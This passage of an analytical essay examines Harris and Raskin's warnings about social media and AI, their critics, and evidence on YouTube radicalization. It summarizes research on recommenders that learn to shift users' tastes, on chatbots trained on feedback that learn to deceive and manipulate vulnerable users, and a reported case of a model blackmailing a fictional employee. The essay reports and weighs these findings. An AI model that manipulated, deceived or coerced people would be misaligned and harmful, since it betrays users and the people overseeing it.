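3. Optimizing the proxy exploits human weaknesses. Past some point, it is cheaper to hold people through loneliness, vanity or habit than to be more useful to them.
4. Society comes to depend on the product, and after that the harm is hard to undo.
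5. So the time to act is early, before people depend on it.

In *The race no one can win*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, Raskin says that Google held back a chatbot at least as good as ChatGPT until OpenAI's launch set off the race. He adds that OpenAI hurried because it had heard that Anthropic might release a model. Harris told another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), that AI companions bring back social media's targets for how often and how long people use a product. His example was Character.AI, whose young users can talk for hours a day to copies of fictional characters.

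The call to act early faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody knows what it will do, and by the time people know, it is hard to change. The critics answer that they do know. The Center for Humane Technology, which Harris and Raskin founded, says they can "see around corners" by applying Charlie Munger's maxim about incentives and outcomes. The Center's *The Issues* adds that changing the incentives will change the outcomes.

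Harris says he foresaw the damage during a hike in Santa Cruz in 2013, though he could not tell whether it would take five years or ten. He and Raskin both say that nearly all their predictions came true. Raskin also says that market incentives spoil a technology's early promise in 95% to 99% of cases, but he does not name the cases he counted.

The maxim is easier to apply after the event than before it. A company has several incentives at once, and people who know the outcome can pick the incentive that fits it. In Senate testimony in 2021, Harris and Facebook's Monika Bickert both reasoned from the company's interests but reached opposite conclusions about what it would do.

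### How a recommender could learn to change its users

The claim that optimizing a proxy exploits people has technical support independent of anyone's forecasting record. In a simple example, a feed has two kinds of item, calm and outrage, and a user clicks on calm items half the time. The user's chance of clicking on outrage starts slightly lower, at 0.4, but rises by 0.1 with every outrage item shown, up to 0.9. The system shows ten items and optimizes only for clicks.

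| Chance of a click on item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Always outrage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares the 0.5 chance of a click on a calm item with the 0.4 chance on outrage, and shows the calm item. The choice is the same next time, so it keeps showing calm items and earns 5.0 clicks in total. A system that plans further ahead shows outrage, which earns fewer clicks at first but more later. The two strategies are level after three items, at 1.5 clicks each, and outrage leads from the fourth item on. By the end, outrage has earned 7.5 clicks, and the user clicks on it nine times in ten.

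Looking only one step ahead is an incomplete safeguard, because a system can still end up with the same angry user without planning to. Suppose a one-step system shows outrage twice by chance while trying out unfamiliar items. The chance of a click is then 0.6, and outrage is the better choice from there on.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study a version of the mechanism Stuart Russell described, in which a system scores better by making its users easier to predict. They point out that the system might drive away users who are hard to predict, as well as change users' tastes. They call an incentive "present" if the behavior would raise the system's score, "revealed" if the system would learn the behavior given enough training, and "pursued" if the system actually does it.

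One-step learning usually keeps the incentive hidden. But Krueger and his co-authors added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In simple tests, the learners often began to give up reward now for reward later, because those that happened to improve their own future conditions scored well and were copied. In a simulated news feed, the same training made predictions accurate sooner and also changed users' interests more. An engineer could therefore bring out the incentive just by changing the training procedure, without changing the stated goal.

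In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe an algorithm that learned such a strategy. It recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. With left-wing users, it used about the first quarter of the session to identify their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half switched to left-wing ones, which they did click. Showing the right-wing articles first produced more clicks overall because the researchers had assumed, following studies of social media users, that articles from the opposing side push people further toward their own. The algorithm did not use this strategy with centrists, whom it could not push. The left-wing users became more partisan by seeing the other side,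 which is nearly the reverse of the filter bubble that Harris described to the senators.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used another simulation to measure how much engagement a company would lose by avoiding shifts in its users' tastes. A recommender that planned ahead earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for a one-step version. When the same recommendations were scored by the tastes users had at the start, the planner's score fell to −0.08, against 1.99 for the one-step version. A penalty for shifting tastes raised the planner's score on the original tastes to 6.21 but cut its engagement score to 5.28, about 30% less than without the penalty. A company racing its rivals would be reluctant to give up that much engagement.

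These results prove that an incentive to change users can exist and that standard learning algorithms can find it. They don't show that deployed systems act on it, because in every case the researchers decided how users change. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news feed happens "by construction", and Carroll's team chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on the incentive. The toy example has the same weakness. If each outrage item added 0.02 to the chance of a click instead of 0.1, ten of them would produce only 4.9 clicks, and the planner would keep showing calm items unless it looked at least twelve steps ahead.

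A simulation has to assume how easily real people change rather than measure it. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 articles, warns that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may not reflect what happens in the world. Only evidence from YouTube and its viewers can establish what YouTube's recommendations did.

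Planning ahead can also protect users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a user who falls for clickbait, feels cheated and trusts the feed less afterward. A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead stops because it would lose later clicks. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Bickert's defense of Facebook used the same reasoning. Pursuing engagement can work for or against users, depending on how they react and how far ahead the system plans.

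The same paper extends the analysis to chatbots. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of finished answers, which may already have swayed the people rating them. Training can therefore reward chatbots for flattering users, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This finding links feeds and chatbots more closely on a technical level than the phrase "race for intimacy" does, although the experiment too relies on simulated people.

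### Subscriptions, trust and the size of the harm

One objection to the premise about proxies is that many people pay for chatbots, while hardly anyone paid for Facebook. A company that sells advertising can earn more from every extra minute of use, but one that charges a flat $20 a month earns nothing from that minute and has to pay for the computing. Olson (2025), in *Ads ruined social media. Now they're coming to AI*, argued that subscriptions had led companies to design chatbots for maximum usefulness, but warned that this would not last because subscription revenue has a limit.

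The warning soon proved right about OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ads put a company's incentives somewhat at odds with its users' and called them a "last resort". Just over a year later, in January 2026, Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) reported that ads were coming to the free and low-priced versions of ChatGPT, but not to the more expensive plans. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned over the ads in February and wrote that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), Hitzig did not think ads were bad in themselves. Project Liberty's *Ads have entered the AI chat*, however, quotes an essay by Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology that calls ads in chatbots "a fundamental breach of trust".

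Harris also has a reply that does not depend on ads. He told The Great Simplification that OpenAI has taken on so much debt that it must show investors growth in users, usage and subscribers. On this view, it wants people to keep coming back even if it earns nothing from the visit. This supports the premise that AI companies seek engagement, but it weakens the comparison with social media. A company can win subscribers by exploiting loneliness or by making a better product, and the need for growth does not determine which is cheaper. The continuity argument therefore applies best to free chatbots with ads and to companion apps, and less well to software that businesses buy to get work done.

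A rival can also compete on trust. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes trustworthiness as a way for AI companies to stand out when the technology becomes a commodity, but leaves open whether subscriptions can keep them profitable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why I Deleted ChatGPT After Three Years* suggests that Anthropic may not need ads because it sells mainly to businesses. Some customers seem to switch on principle. Harris recalled that after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, ChatGPT lost subscribers while downloads of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, surged. Switching is also easier than it was on social media, where leaving Facebook meant leaving friends behind. But an AI companion that remembers years of conversation might be just as hard to leave.

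Harris thinks such switching makes things only "slightly better", because the arms race continues and even the better companies are not fully safe. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues more precisely, in discussing advertising, that a developer optimizes for its main source of revenue and maintains the quality of its service only enough to prevent an exodus of users. If so, competition sets a minimum standard, which should be higher where users can leave easily.

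Companies in the AI race also don't always release everything at once. Raskin gives Anthropic some credit for how it handled Mythos, a model that turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic first gave it to about 40 companies so they could start repairing their software. The claim that no company can be careful unless its rivals are too is therefore too strong, though a delay like this is a much smaller step than leaving the race.

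Even if all the premises hold, an incentive alone does not determine how large a harm will be. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a crude rule that was not designed to polarize anyone got about as many clicks as the algorithm's learned strategy, so a company could have protected its users while losing few clicks. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, protecting users meant a large loss of engagement. Outside simulations, laws, reputations and users' own resistance also limit what a company does, and Munger's maxim offers no way to weigh them against the incentive.

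Harris concedes part of this when he admits that he did not foresee how bad polarization would become. Raskin answers, in the Masters of Scale interview, that the alternative to prediction is waiting for large-scale catastrophes. That is a good argument for easy precautions, such as the 2022 proposal that companies estimate how a new recommender will shift users' tastes before they release it. The argument is weaker for burdensome precautions, because judging whether they are justified requires a rough idea of how large the harm would be.

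The premise that harm is hard to undo has also become less certain, partly because of evidence the critics themselves cite. Raskin now celebrates the countries that have banned, or promised to ban, social media for children under 16. Society can evidently loosen its dependence on a product, though these bans came more than a decade after Harris's first slides.

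## The case that the critics overstated both technologies

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who regards the AI campaign as a panic, thinks Harris and Raskin first exaggerated what feeds do to people and then exaggerated what chatbots will do. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, and the writer Cory Doctorow have a different complaint, that critics of this kind believe the companies' own advertising. Maria Farrell, a writer on technology and rights, and Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology, object to who the critics are and how little they ask for. Hostile reviews often combine these complaints, which fit together rather badly.

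### The same panic twice

Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* responds to the 2023 talk by comparing it almost point by point with the Netflix film. She writes that both credit a technology with godlike power over people, blame it alone for harms that have several causes, and turn software into a character. The film has three scheming algorithms, and in the talk Harris and Raskin coin the name "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay creature of Jewish folklore. She calls the enterprise "Panic-as-a-Business". She also notes that Harris used plenty of outrageous language after telling *60 Minutes* in 2022 that such language gets shared more.

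Steven Levy of *Wired* was just as unimpressed when he heard the talk in New York, and wrote an article called "How to Start an AI Panic". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) reports that he likened the talk to *The Social Dilemma*, whose tone he compared to that of *Reefer Madness*, an old propaganda film about cannabis. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* called a *New York Times* essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari "bananas", and the professor Noah Giansiracusa called its comparison of AI with a doomed airplane "wildly misleading". The comparison rested on a disputed survey of AI researchers, about which Harris told the journalist Kara Swisher, "Don't trust one survey."

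The Daily Beast also collected mistakes from the earlier campaign. Harris had claimed that reading one email makes the liver dump glucose and cholesterol into the blood. In *The Social Dilemma* he said that nobody got upset when bicycles showed up, but plenty of people did. That mistake matters more than most because he was using the bicycle to argue that alarm about social media was not just the usual panic over a new invention. His Senate testimony contains the basis for a better reply, that a feed adapts to what each user does, while a bicycle or a radio serial is the same for everyone.

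According to the article, the social media critics pivoted to AI for commercial reasons, to compete with people who predicted extinction and were getting the interviews. That may be true of some of them, but Harris was already warning the Senate about AI in 2019, when doing so brought much less publicity.

His opponents are not always fair to him either. Both The Daily Beast and Weiss-Blatt criticize Harris for telling the broadcaster Glenn Beck that he would refuse an AI cure for the cancer that killed his mother. But he said he would refuse it if the whole world went extinct a year later, and hardly anyone would accept that trade. The real disagreement is over whether anyone faces such a choice. Harris answered "But it's real" when Swisher compared it to a dinner-party question.

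The Daily Beast is more convincing when it argues that needless alarm itself causes harm. Its examples include the obstruction of nuclear power, which raised carbon emissions, and the fear of overpopulation, which led to forced sterilizations in China.

Weiss-Blatt found the same habits in the 2026 film. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reports that reviewers praised its energy, range and access to important people, but often complained that director Daniel Roher hardly challenged anyone. One reviewer thought the first half played like an "overlong advertisement for the technology". Weiss-Blatt adds that Harris appears as a moderate between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, and that his call to action ends the film. She also disputes three statements that Roher let pass:

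- Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, says that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the experimenters put heavy pressure on the model and went through hundreds of prompts to get that result. Both can be right. A model may do something that nobody taught it, in a situation that researchers designed to bring it out, but viewers needed to hear about the design.
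- Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, says that the law regulates selling a sandwich more than developing AI. She lists the laws that already apply to AI, including consumer protection, employment and antitrust law. But these apply to sandwich shops too, so the list doesn't settle the comparison.
- The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centers could leave people without drinking water. Here Weiss-Blatt has useful numbers. In Maricopa County, Arizona, data centers used about 905 million gallons in a year, while golf courses used 29 billion.

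### What a resemblance to old panics proves

Amy Orben, a psychologist, offers a more careful account of why these alarms recur. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared many of them to alcoholics. Orben finds much the same fears about novels, comic books, television and video games. She describes a cycle with four stages:

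1. The public starts to worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of children, and blames it for some trend that was already troubling people.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look tough on an industry, and leave scientists to find the answer.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. They first ask whether the new thing harms children in general, and only later which children, which content and how.
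4. Before they have an answer, a newer technology arrives and everyone's attention moves to that.

The critics' move from feeds to chatbots looks a lot like the fourth stage. But public worry about feeds has not faded when expected, as the recent bans on social media for children show.

People who cite Orben sometimes claim more than she does. The notes to *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, a podcast on which she was a guest, place *The Social Dilemma* in a tradition of "fear mongers". In her paper, however, Orben argues that panics usually end because something newer comes along, which can happen without anyone showing that the fear was groundless. The fact that parents no longer worry about radio serials therefore does not prove that the serials were harmless.

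Orben also expects that someone will eventually invent a technology that does real damage, and she accepts Collingridge's point that proof of harm may come too late to be useful. She thinks it is too extreme to make companies prove that a product is harmless, which is roughly what Harris and Raskin want from AI developers. But she wants governments to act early on incomplete evidence, watch what happens and correct their mistakes.

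The resemblance proves little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new technologies do serious harm, and that the public panics about 9 of those 10 and about 54 of the 90 harmless ones. Then only 9 of the 63 panics, or 14%, are justified, but a technology that causes a panic is still slightly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random (10%). A panic would be evidence of safety only if people panicked more readily about harmless things than about harmful ones. Good real figures would be hard to get, partly because people don't usually apply the word "panic" to alarms that proved correct, such as those over asbestos or leaded gasoline.

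Weiss-Blatt also called the end of this panic too early. In a Techdirt review of 2024, she wrote that AI panic had peaked and then fallen, citing the veto of a California safety bill and second thoughts in Europe about the AI Act. But in June 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic proposed a way to enforce an optional pause or slowdown in AI development. In Orben's history, the industry is normally the target of the alarm, so when a developer joins in, either its staff have seen something worrying or alarm is good for its business.

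### Believing the advertising

Vinsel favors the commercial explanation. In 2021 he coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised power but calls it harmful instead of beneficial. The Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the idea to claims of AI doom.

Doctorow has made the fullest case against the earlier claims about social media. In *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, a 2022 post on his blog Pluralistic, he notes that Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium, which they justify by saying that their data and machine learning let them steer what people do. He finds it "genuinely weird" that critics who catch these companies lying about everything else believe them about this. He points out that Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. He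 had already written in Boing Boing (2020) that the idea of a "mind-control ray" gives the companies far too much credit.

Doctorow's best example is an experiment in which Facebook tried to raise turnout in an American election by showing messages to 61 million users. About 280,000 extra people voted. He puts the effect at 0.39%, or roughly four more voters in an average precinct, and expects it to shrink as people get used to such messages.

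He goes too far when he adds that margins of 0.39% don't decide American elections. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 and Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by smaller margins. A company with billions of users that showed the message only to one party's supporters might therefore change a close result, even if it barely influenced the typical user.

Doctorow does think the platforms do harm. In his account, surveillance does harm by making people easier to find, rather than by persuading them. It helps sellers of quack remedies reach people who already distrust medicine, and it helps racists find one another. He attributes the rest of the harm to monopoly, arguing that people who watch large companies capture their regulators have good reason to stop trusting official sources of truth.

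This argument seriously weakens some of Harris's Senate testimony, especially the "voodoo doll" and "checkmate humanity" claims. It is consistent with Arvind Narayanan's finding that ranking models predict individuals poorly. It weakens the complaint about infinite scroll much less, because infinite scroll requires no special knowledge of anyone's mind. It also leaves open whether a feed can slowly shift its users' tastes.

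Doctorow has extended the argument to AI. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says AI companies promise investors that a boss will fire a worker, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. According to the introduction to a 2026 interview, *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, he regards this as a speculative fantasy because the systems can't do what the salesmen say. The criticism applies readily to Harris, who treats OpenAI's ambition to replace all paid mental work as a forecast.

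The objection has aged badly as a claim about capability. By late 2026 the best models could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove. Hacking is the clearest case, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. Anthropic's decision to delay the general release of Mythos was undoubtedly good publicity, but Simon Willison, an independent software developer, also thought that restricting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary". Older reassurances about consciousness now miss the point, because software doesn't need to be conscious to break into a bank. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, for example, told readers that a chatbot was no more conscious than autocorrect.

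Even Doctorow concedes in Pluralistic (2026) that programmers who are excited about their AI tools "have a point", as long as they decide when and how to use them.

The charge of criti-hype still has force where nobody has shown that a technology has the power attributed to it. Weiss-Blatt's example is Google's claim that one of its models had learned Bengali without being trained on it, when the training data included Bengali. AlphaPersuade, the superhuman persuader that Harris and Raskin imagined, may be another, because a model that is good at mathematics or hacking can't necessarily change people's minds. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* recounts that Vinsel has since complained that critical researchers prefer hyped technologies that few people use to those already doing harm. His complaint is fair about AlphaPersuade, but not about chatbots, which a great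 many people now use.

Blix and Glimmer, two other critics of the industry, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that the argument about hype is a distraction. They compare AI to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which took over the market by being cheap, even though much of it soon fell apart. A mediocre model can push down wages in the same way, because an employer only needs a substitute that is good enough for the price. They add that an error-prone system can be useful to a government that wants to frighten people, since nobody knows whom it will flag next. If they are right, a product can still do harm when the company selling it has exaggerated what it can do.

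### The insiders and the people they displaced

Farrell published "The Prodigal Techbro" in The Conversationalist (2020) six months before *The Social Dilemma* reached Netflix. In the biblical parable, the prodigal son wastes his inheritance, ends up starving in a pigsty and goes home prepared to work as a servant. Farrell writes that former technology executives skip the pigsty and go straight from a well-paid job to book deals and TED talks, keeping their status throughout. She names Harris and Roger McNamee, and says she wishes them well. But she also names people who needed no conversion, such as Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein of Privacy International, who has worked on technology and human rights for over 20 years. She asks why anyone would do the right thing from the beginning if the converts get all the attention.

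She also worries that former insiders propose remedies that offer "reassurance, not revolution", because they have a stake in the industry. When the film appeared, she repeated the charge in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020).

Loeb's *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers* is much angrier. He writes that the insiders are fools if they did not see the dangers in what they were building, and liars if they saw them and carried on. He compares them to a reformed arsonist, who may have useful tips on fire safety but is still an arsonist. Loeb lists scholars the film left out, including Safiya Noble, who studies how algorithms reinforce racism, and Virginia Eubanks, who studies how governments try out surveillance on the poor. He also dislikes the invented movement that the teenage boy joins, the "Extreme Center", because it let the film-makers avoid saying that real recommendations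 might well have led him to the far right. He observes that, after all the alarm, the film's advice is to turn off notifications and avoid recommended videos.

Loeb's view that the critics must be either fools or liars is too simple for Harris, who circulated his slides only two years after joining Google and left when the company didn't change. It fits Raskin, the inventor of infinite scroll, better. In any case, a person's past does not make their claims false, and former designers are good witnesses to how designers hold attention.

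But an insider has authority only on the subjects he worked on. Milken Institute's *Tristan Harris*, a recent biography, says that he "accurately" raised the alarm about social media in 2013, then moves directly to his warnings about artificial general intelligence. Harris's years at Google taught him far more about social media than about artificial general intelligence.

The charge of timidity was fairer in 2019, when Harris told senators that only about 1,000 people needed to change what they were doing. The Center's 2026 campaign for new laws goes much further than turning off notifications, though Loeb would go further still and dismantle Google and Facebook.

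### Why the objections don't add up

The objectors disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with Harris:

| | Is the harm serious? | Is the technology as powerful as the critics say? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt | Some of it, such as deepfakes and bias, but not the catastrophes | No | Less alarm, and caution about strict AI laws |
| Doctorow | Yes, mostly through monopoly and attacks on workers | No | Weaken the companies' market power |
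| Farrell | Yes | Not her main concern | Structural change, led by people who were never insiders |
| Loeb | Yes, and the film plays it down | Largely yes | Dismantle Google and Facebook |

Loeb and Weiss-Blatt both accuse a documentary of false balance, but for opposite reasons. Loeb thinks *The Social Dilemma* was too polite to say that one political side was worse, while Weiss-Blatt thinks *The AI Doc* gave alarmists a place beside serious scientists. Weiss-Blatt also can't rely too heavily on the criti-hype argument, because she ends her review by warning that China is racing ahead in AI while Western film-makers talk of doom. That is a threat only if the technology is powerful enough to matter.

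A reader can therefore agree with Farrell that the wrong people became famous and still think Harris was right about feeds, or agree with Doctorow about mind control and still want strict laws. Evidence about YouTube also affects each objection differently. If YouTube's recommendations turned ordinary viewers into extremists, Weiss-Blatt and Doctorow were both wrong about social media, and Loeb was right that the film was too gentle. If the recommendations mostly helped existing extremists find one another, Doctorow's account is the best of the four. Farrell's complaint doesn't depend on what the recommendations did.

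## Whether YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extremism

When Harris told senators that YouTube tilts humanity "towards crazytown", he could have meant any of three things:

1. YouTube recommends extreme videos.
2. Its recommendations lead people to watch extreme videos that they would not otherwise have watched.
3. Watching those videos makes people's beliefs more extreme.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Some studies, such as *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, have tested effects on beliefs, but most studies of YouTube examine what it recommends and what people watch.

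### Three figures from the testimony

Harris's best-known figure is that recommendations drive 70% of YouTube's traffic. The number comes from YouTube, and outsiders cannot check it. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) cites a CNET article for "some 70%" of what people watch. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) cites Quartz for "over 70%". The figure covers music and cooking videos as well as political ones.

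In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to identify the page each person had open just before watching a far-right video. It was another YouTube video 36% of the time and the YouTube homepage 8% of the time, so recommendations could plausibly explain about 44% of these views. The equivalent figure for mainstream left-leaning channels is 51%. The records may understate YouTube's role because they miss some videos playing in background tabs.

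Guillaume Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer, estimated that YouTube had recommended Alex Jones's videos 15 billion times. Harris gave the senators this estimate as a fact, without a method or a range. A recommendation is only a link on the screen, and a video page shows about 20 of them. If viewers clicked on 1% of the links to Jones, they would have watched 150 million videos, which is still a lot. Harris also said that the 15 billion exceeded the combined traffic of the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News, which compares links people may have ignored with pages they opened.

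Bellingcat's study is also weaker support than it sounds. It drew on leaked chat messages from 75 fascist activists, 39 of whom credited the internet with their conversion. That count covers the whole internet, not just YouTube. They discussed YouTube more than any other site, but people find videos through friends, forums and searches as well as recommendations. Because the study looked only at people who became fascists, it cannot show how many others watched the same videos and did not.

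### What YouTube recommends to automated accounts

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019. They compared mainstream media with three groups of channels:

- the Intellectual Dark Web, academics and podcast hosts who discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ;
- the alt-lite, who disown white supremacy but flirt with its ideas;
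- the alt-right, who openly support ideas such as a white ethnostate.

They then simulated users who followed five recommendations at random. YouTube recommended both channels and videos. Simulated users who started from an alt-lite channel came across the alt-right about one time in 25 when they followed channel recommendations, and about one time in 2,000 when they followed video recommendations. Even the video figure is too high, because the simulation left out the many recommendations that led to channels outside the study.

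Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev published a similar audit in 2020, also using visitors with no viewing history. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026), they found that YouTube tended to favor mainstream media over radical or fringe channels. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, a 2022 preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, instead cites the same audit for the finding that 16% of the paths YouTube offered led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Both findings can be true, since a system can favor the mainstream overall and still offer some routes to the fringe.

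YouTube adapts its recommendations to what people have watched, so a visitor with no history is a poor stand-in for a regular viewer. Haroon's team therefore trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds per video, and then followed the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times. The team scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the politics of the people who shared them on Twitter.

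The accounts hardly drifted. Among videos matching an account's own politics, the average score moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing. The team detected no such movement in the three groups in between.

The share of recommendations that came from channels earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, but about 36% of the accounts came across at least one. These findings are compatible because a 2% chance on each of 20 videos gives a 33% chance of meeting at least one. The list is also broad, covering white nationalists and the QAnon conspiracy movement as well as socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web.

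The preprint had described much the same experiment in stronger terms. It reported that YouTube directed users, especially on the right, to "increasingly radical content", based on shifts from 0.78 to 0.83 on the right and from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left. In the published paper, the team no longer found "meaningful increases" in extremity. Anyone citing this experiment for or against Harris should check which version they have.

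### What real viewers watched

Automated accounts can show what YouTube recommends but not how people respond, because the accounts only click as programmed. Browsing records show what people watched, but usually not what else YouTube offered them.

If recommendations were pulling people toward the far right, far-right videos should become more common as a viewing session goes on. Hosseinmardi's team found no such trend in the records for 2016 to 2019. In sessions of 20 videos or more, far-right videos were slightly more common near the start. About 80% of all sessions consisted of a single video, so most were too short for a viewer to move gradually toward more extreme videos. The far-right audience was also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites.

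A slow change over months would not show up within a session, so the team also tracked which kind of political channel each person mainly watched from month to month. Most people kept watching the same kind. About 2% of the viewers of "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive movements without openly endorsing the far right, moved to the far-right group in a given month. That could add up over a year, but 6% of the far-right group, which was by then smaller, moved the other way each month.

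Horta Ribeiro's team followed people who commented on videos and found that some moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. Among those who commented lightly on alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on the alt-lite and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. The share who came from mainstream media channels never passed 6%. The comments do not show whether people moved because of YouTube's recommendations, hosts' appearances on one another's shows, or their own curiosity.

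Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, recorded both what YouTube offered and what people chose. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video. The researchers also did something that most people who talk about rabbit holes had not done, and defined one. They added four conditions in turn and counted what was left:

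| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer follows a recommendation to an "alternative" or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel is of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer does not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer does not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel.

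The definition is broad in that it counts Joe Rogan's podcast as an "alternative" channel, but it excludes anyone who already subscribes to a similar channel, and some of those people may have subscribed after an earlier recommendation. The 3% is also less reassuring than it looks, because if it held for all American adults, it would amount to well over seven million people in under six months. However, watching a Rogan interview does not mean that a viewer has adopted extremist views.

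About 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and people who subscribed to at least one such channel accounted for 85% of the views. Among the 851 participants surveyed about their attitudes two years earlier, hostility toward women strongly predicted who watched extremist channels. YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels 41% of the time when they appeared beside an extremist video, but very rarely when they appeared beside a mainstream one.

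### Bots that start as copies of real people

To isolate the effect of recommendations, a researcher needs to know what the same person would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to approximate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom mainly watched far-right channels when they watched news. Four bots with Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed only recommendations. Of those three, one chose the top link in the sidebar, another chose a random link in the sidebar, and the third chose a random link on the homepage.

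The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

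This is strong evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not leading its typical user to extreme videos, but weaker evidence that its recommendations were harmless. Suppose YouTube recommends 20 videos, 18 more moderate than the last one watched and two more extreme. A bot that picks at random will usually move toward moderate videos, while a person who always picks the most extreme option will move toward extreme ones, with YouTube's help. The real viewers had also already been using recommendations, so the experiment does not show what they would have watched without them.

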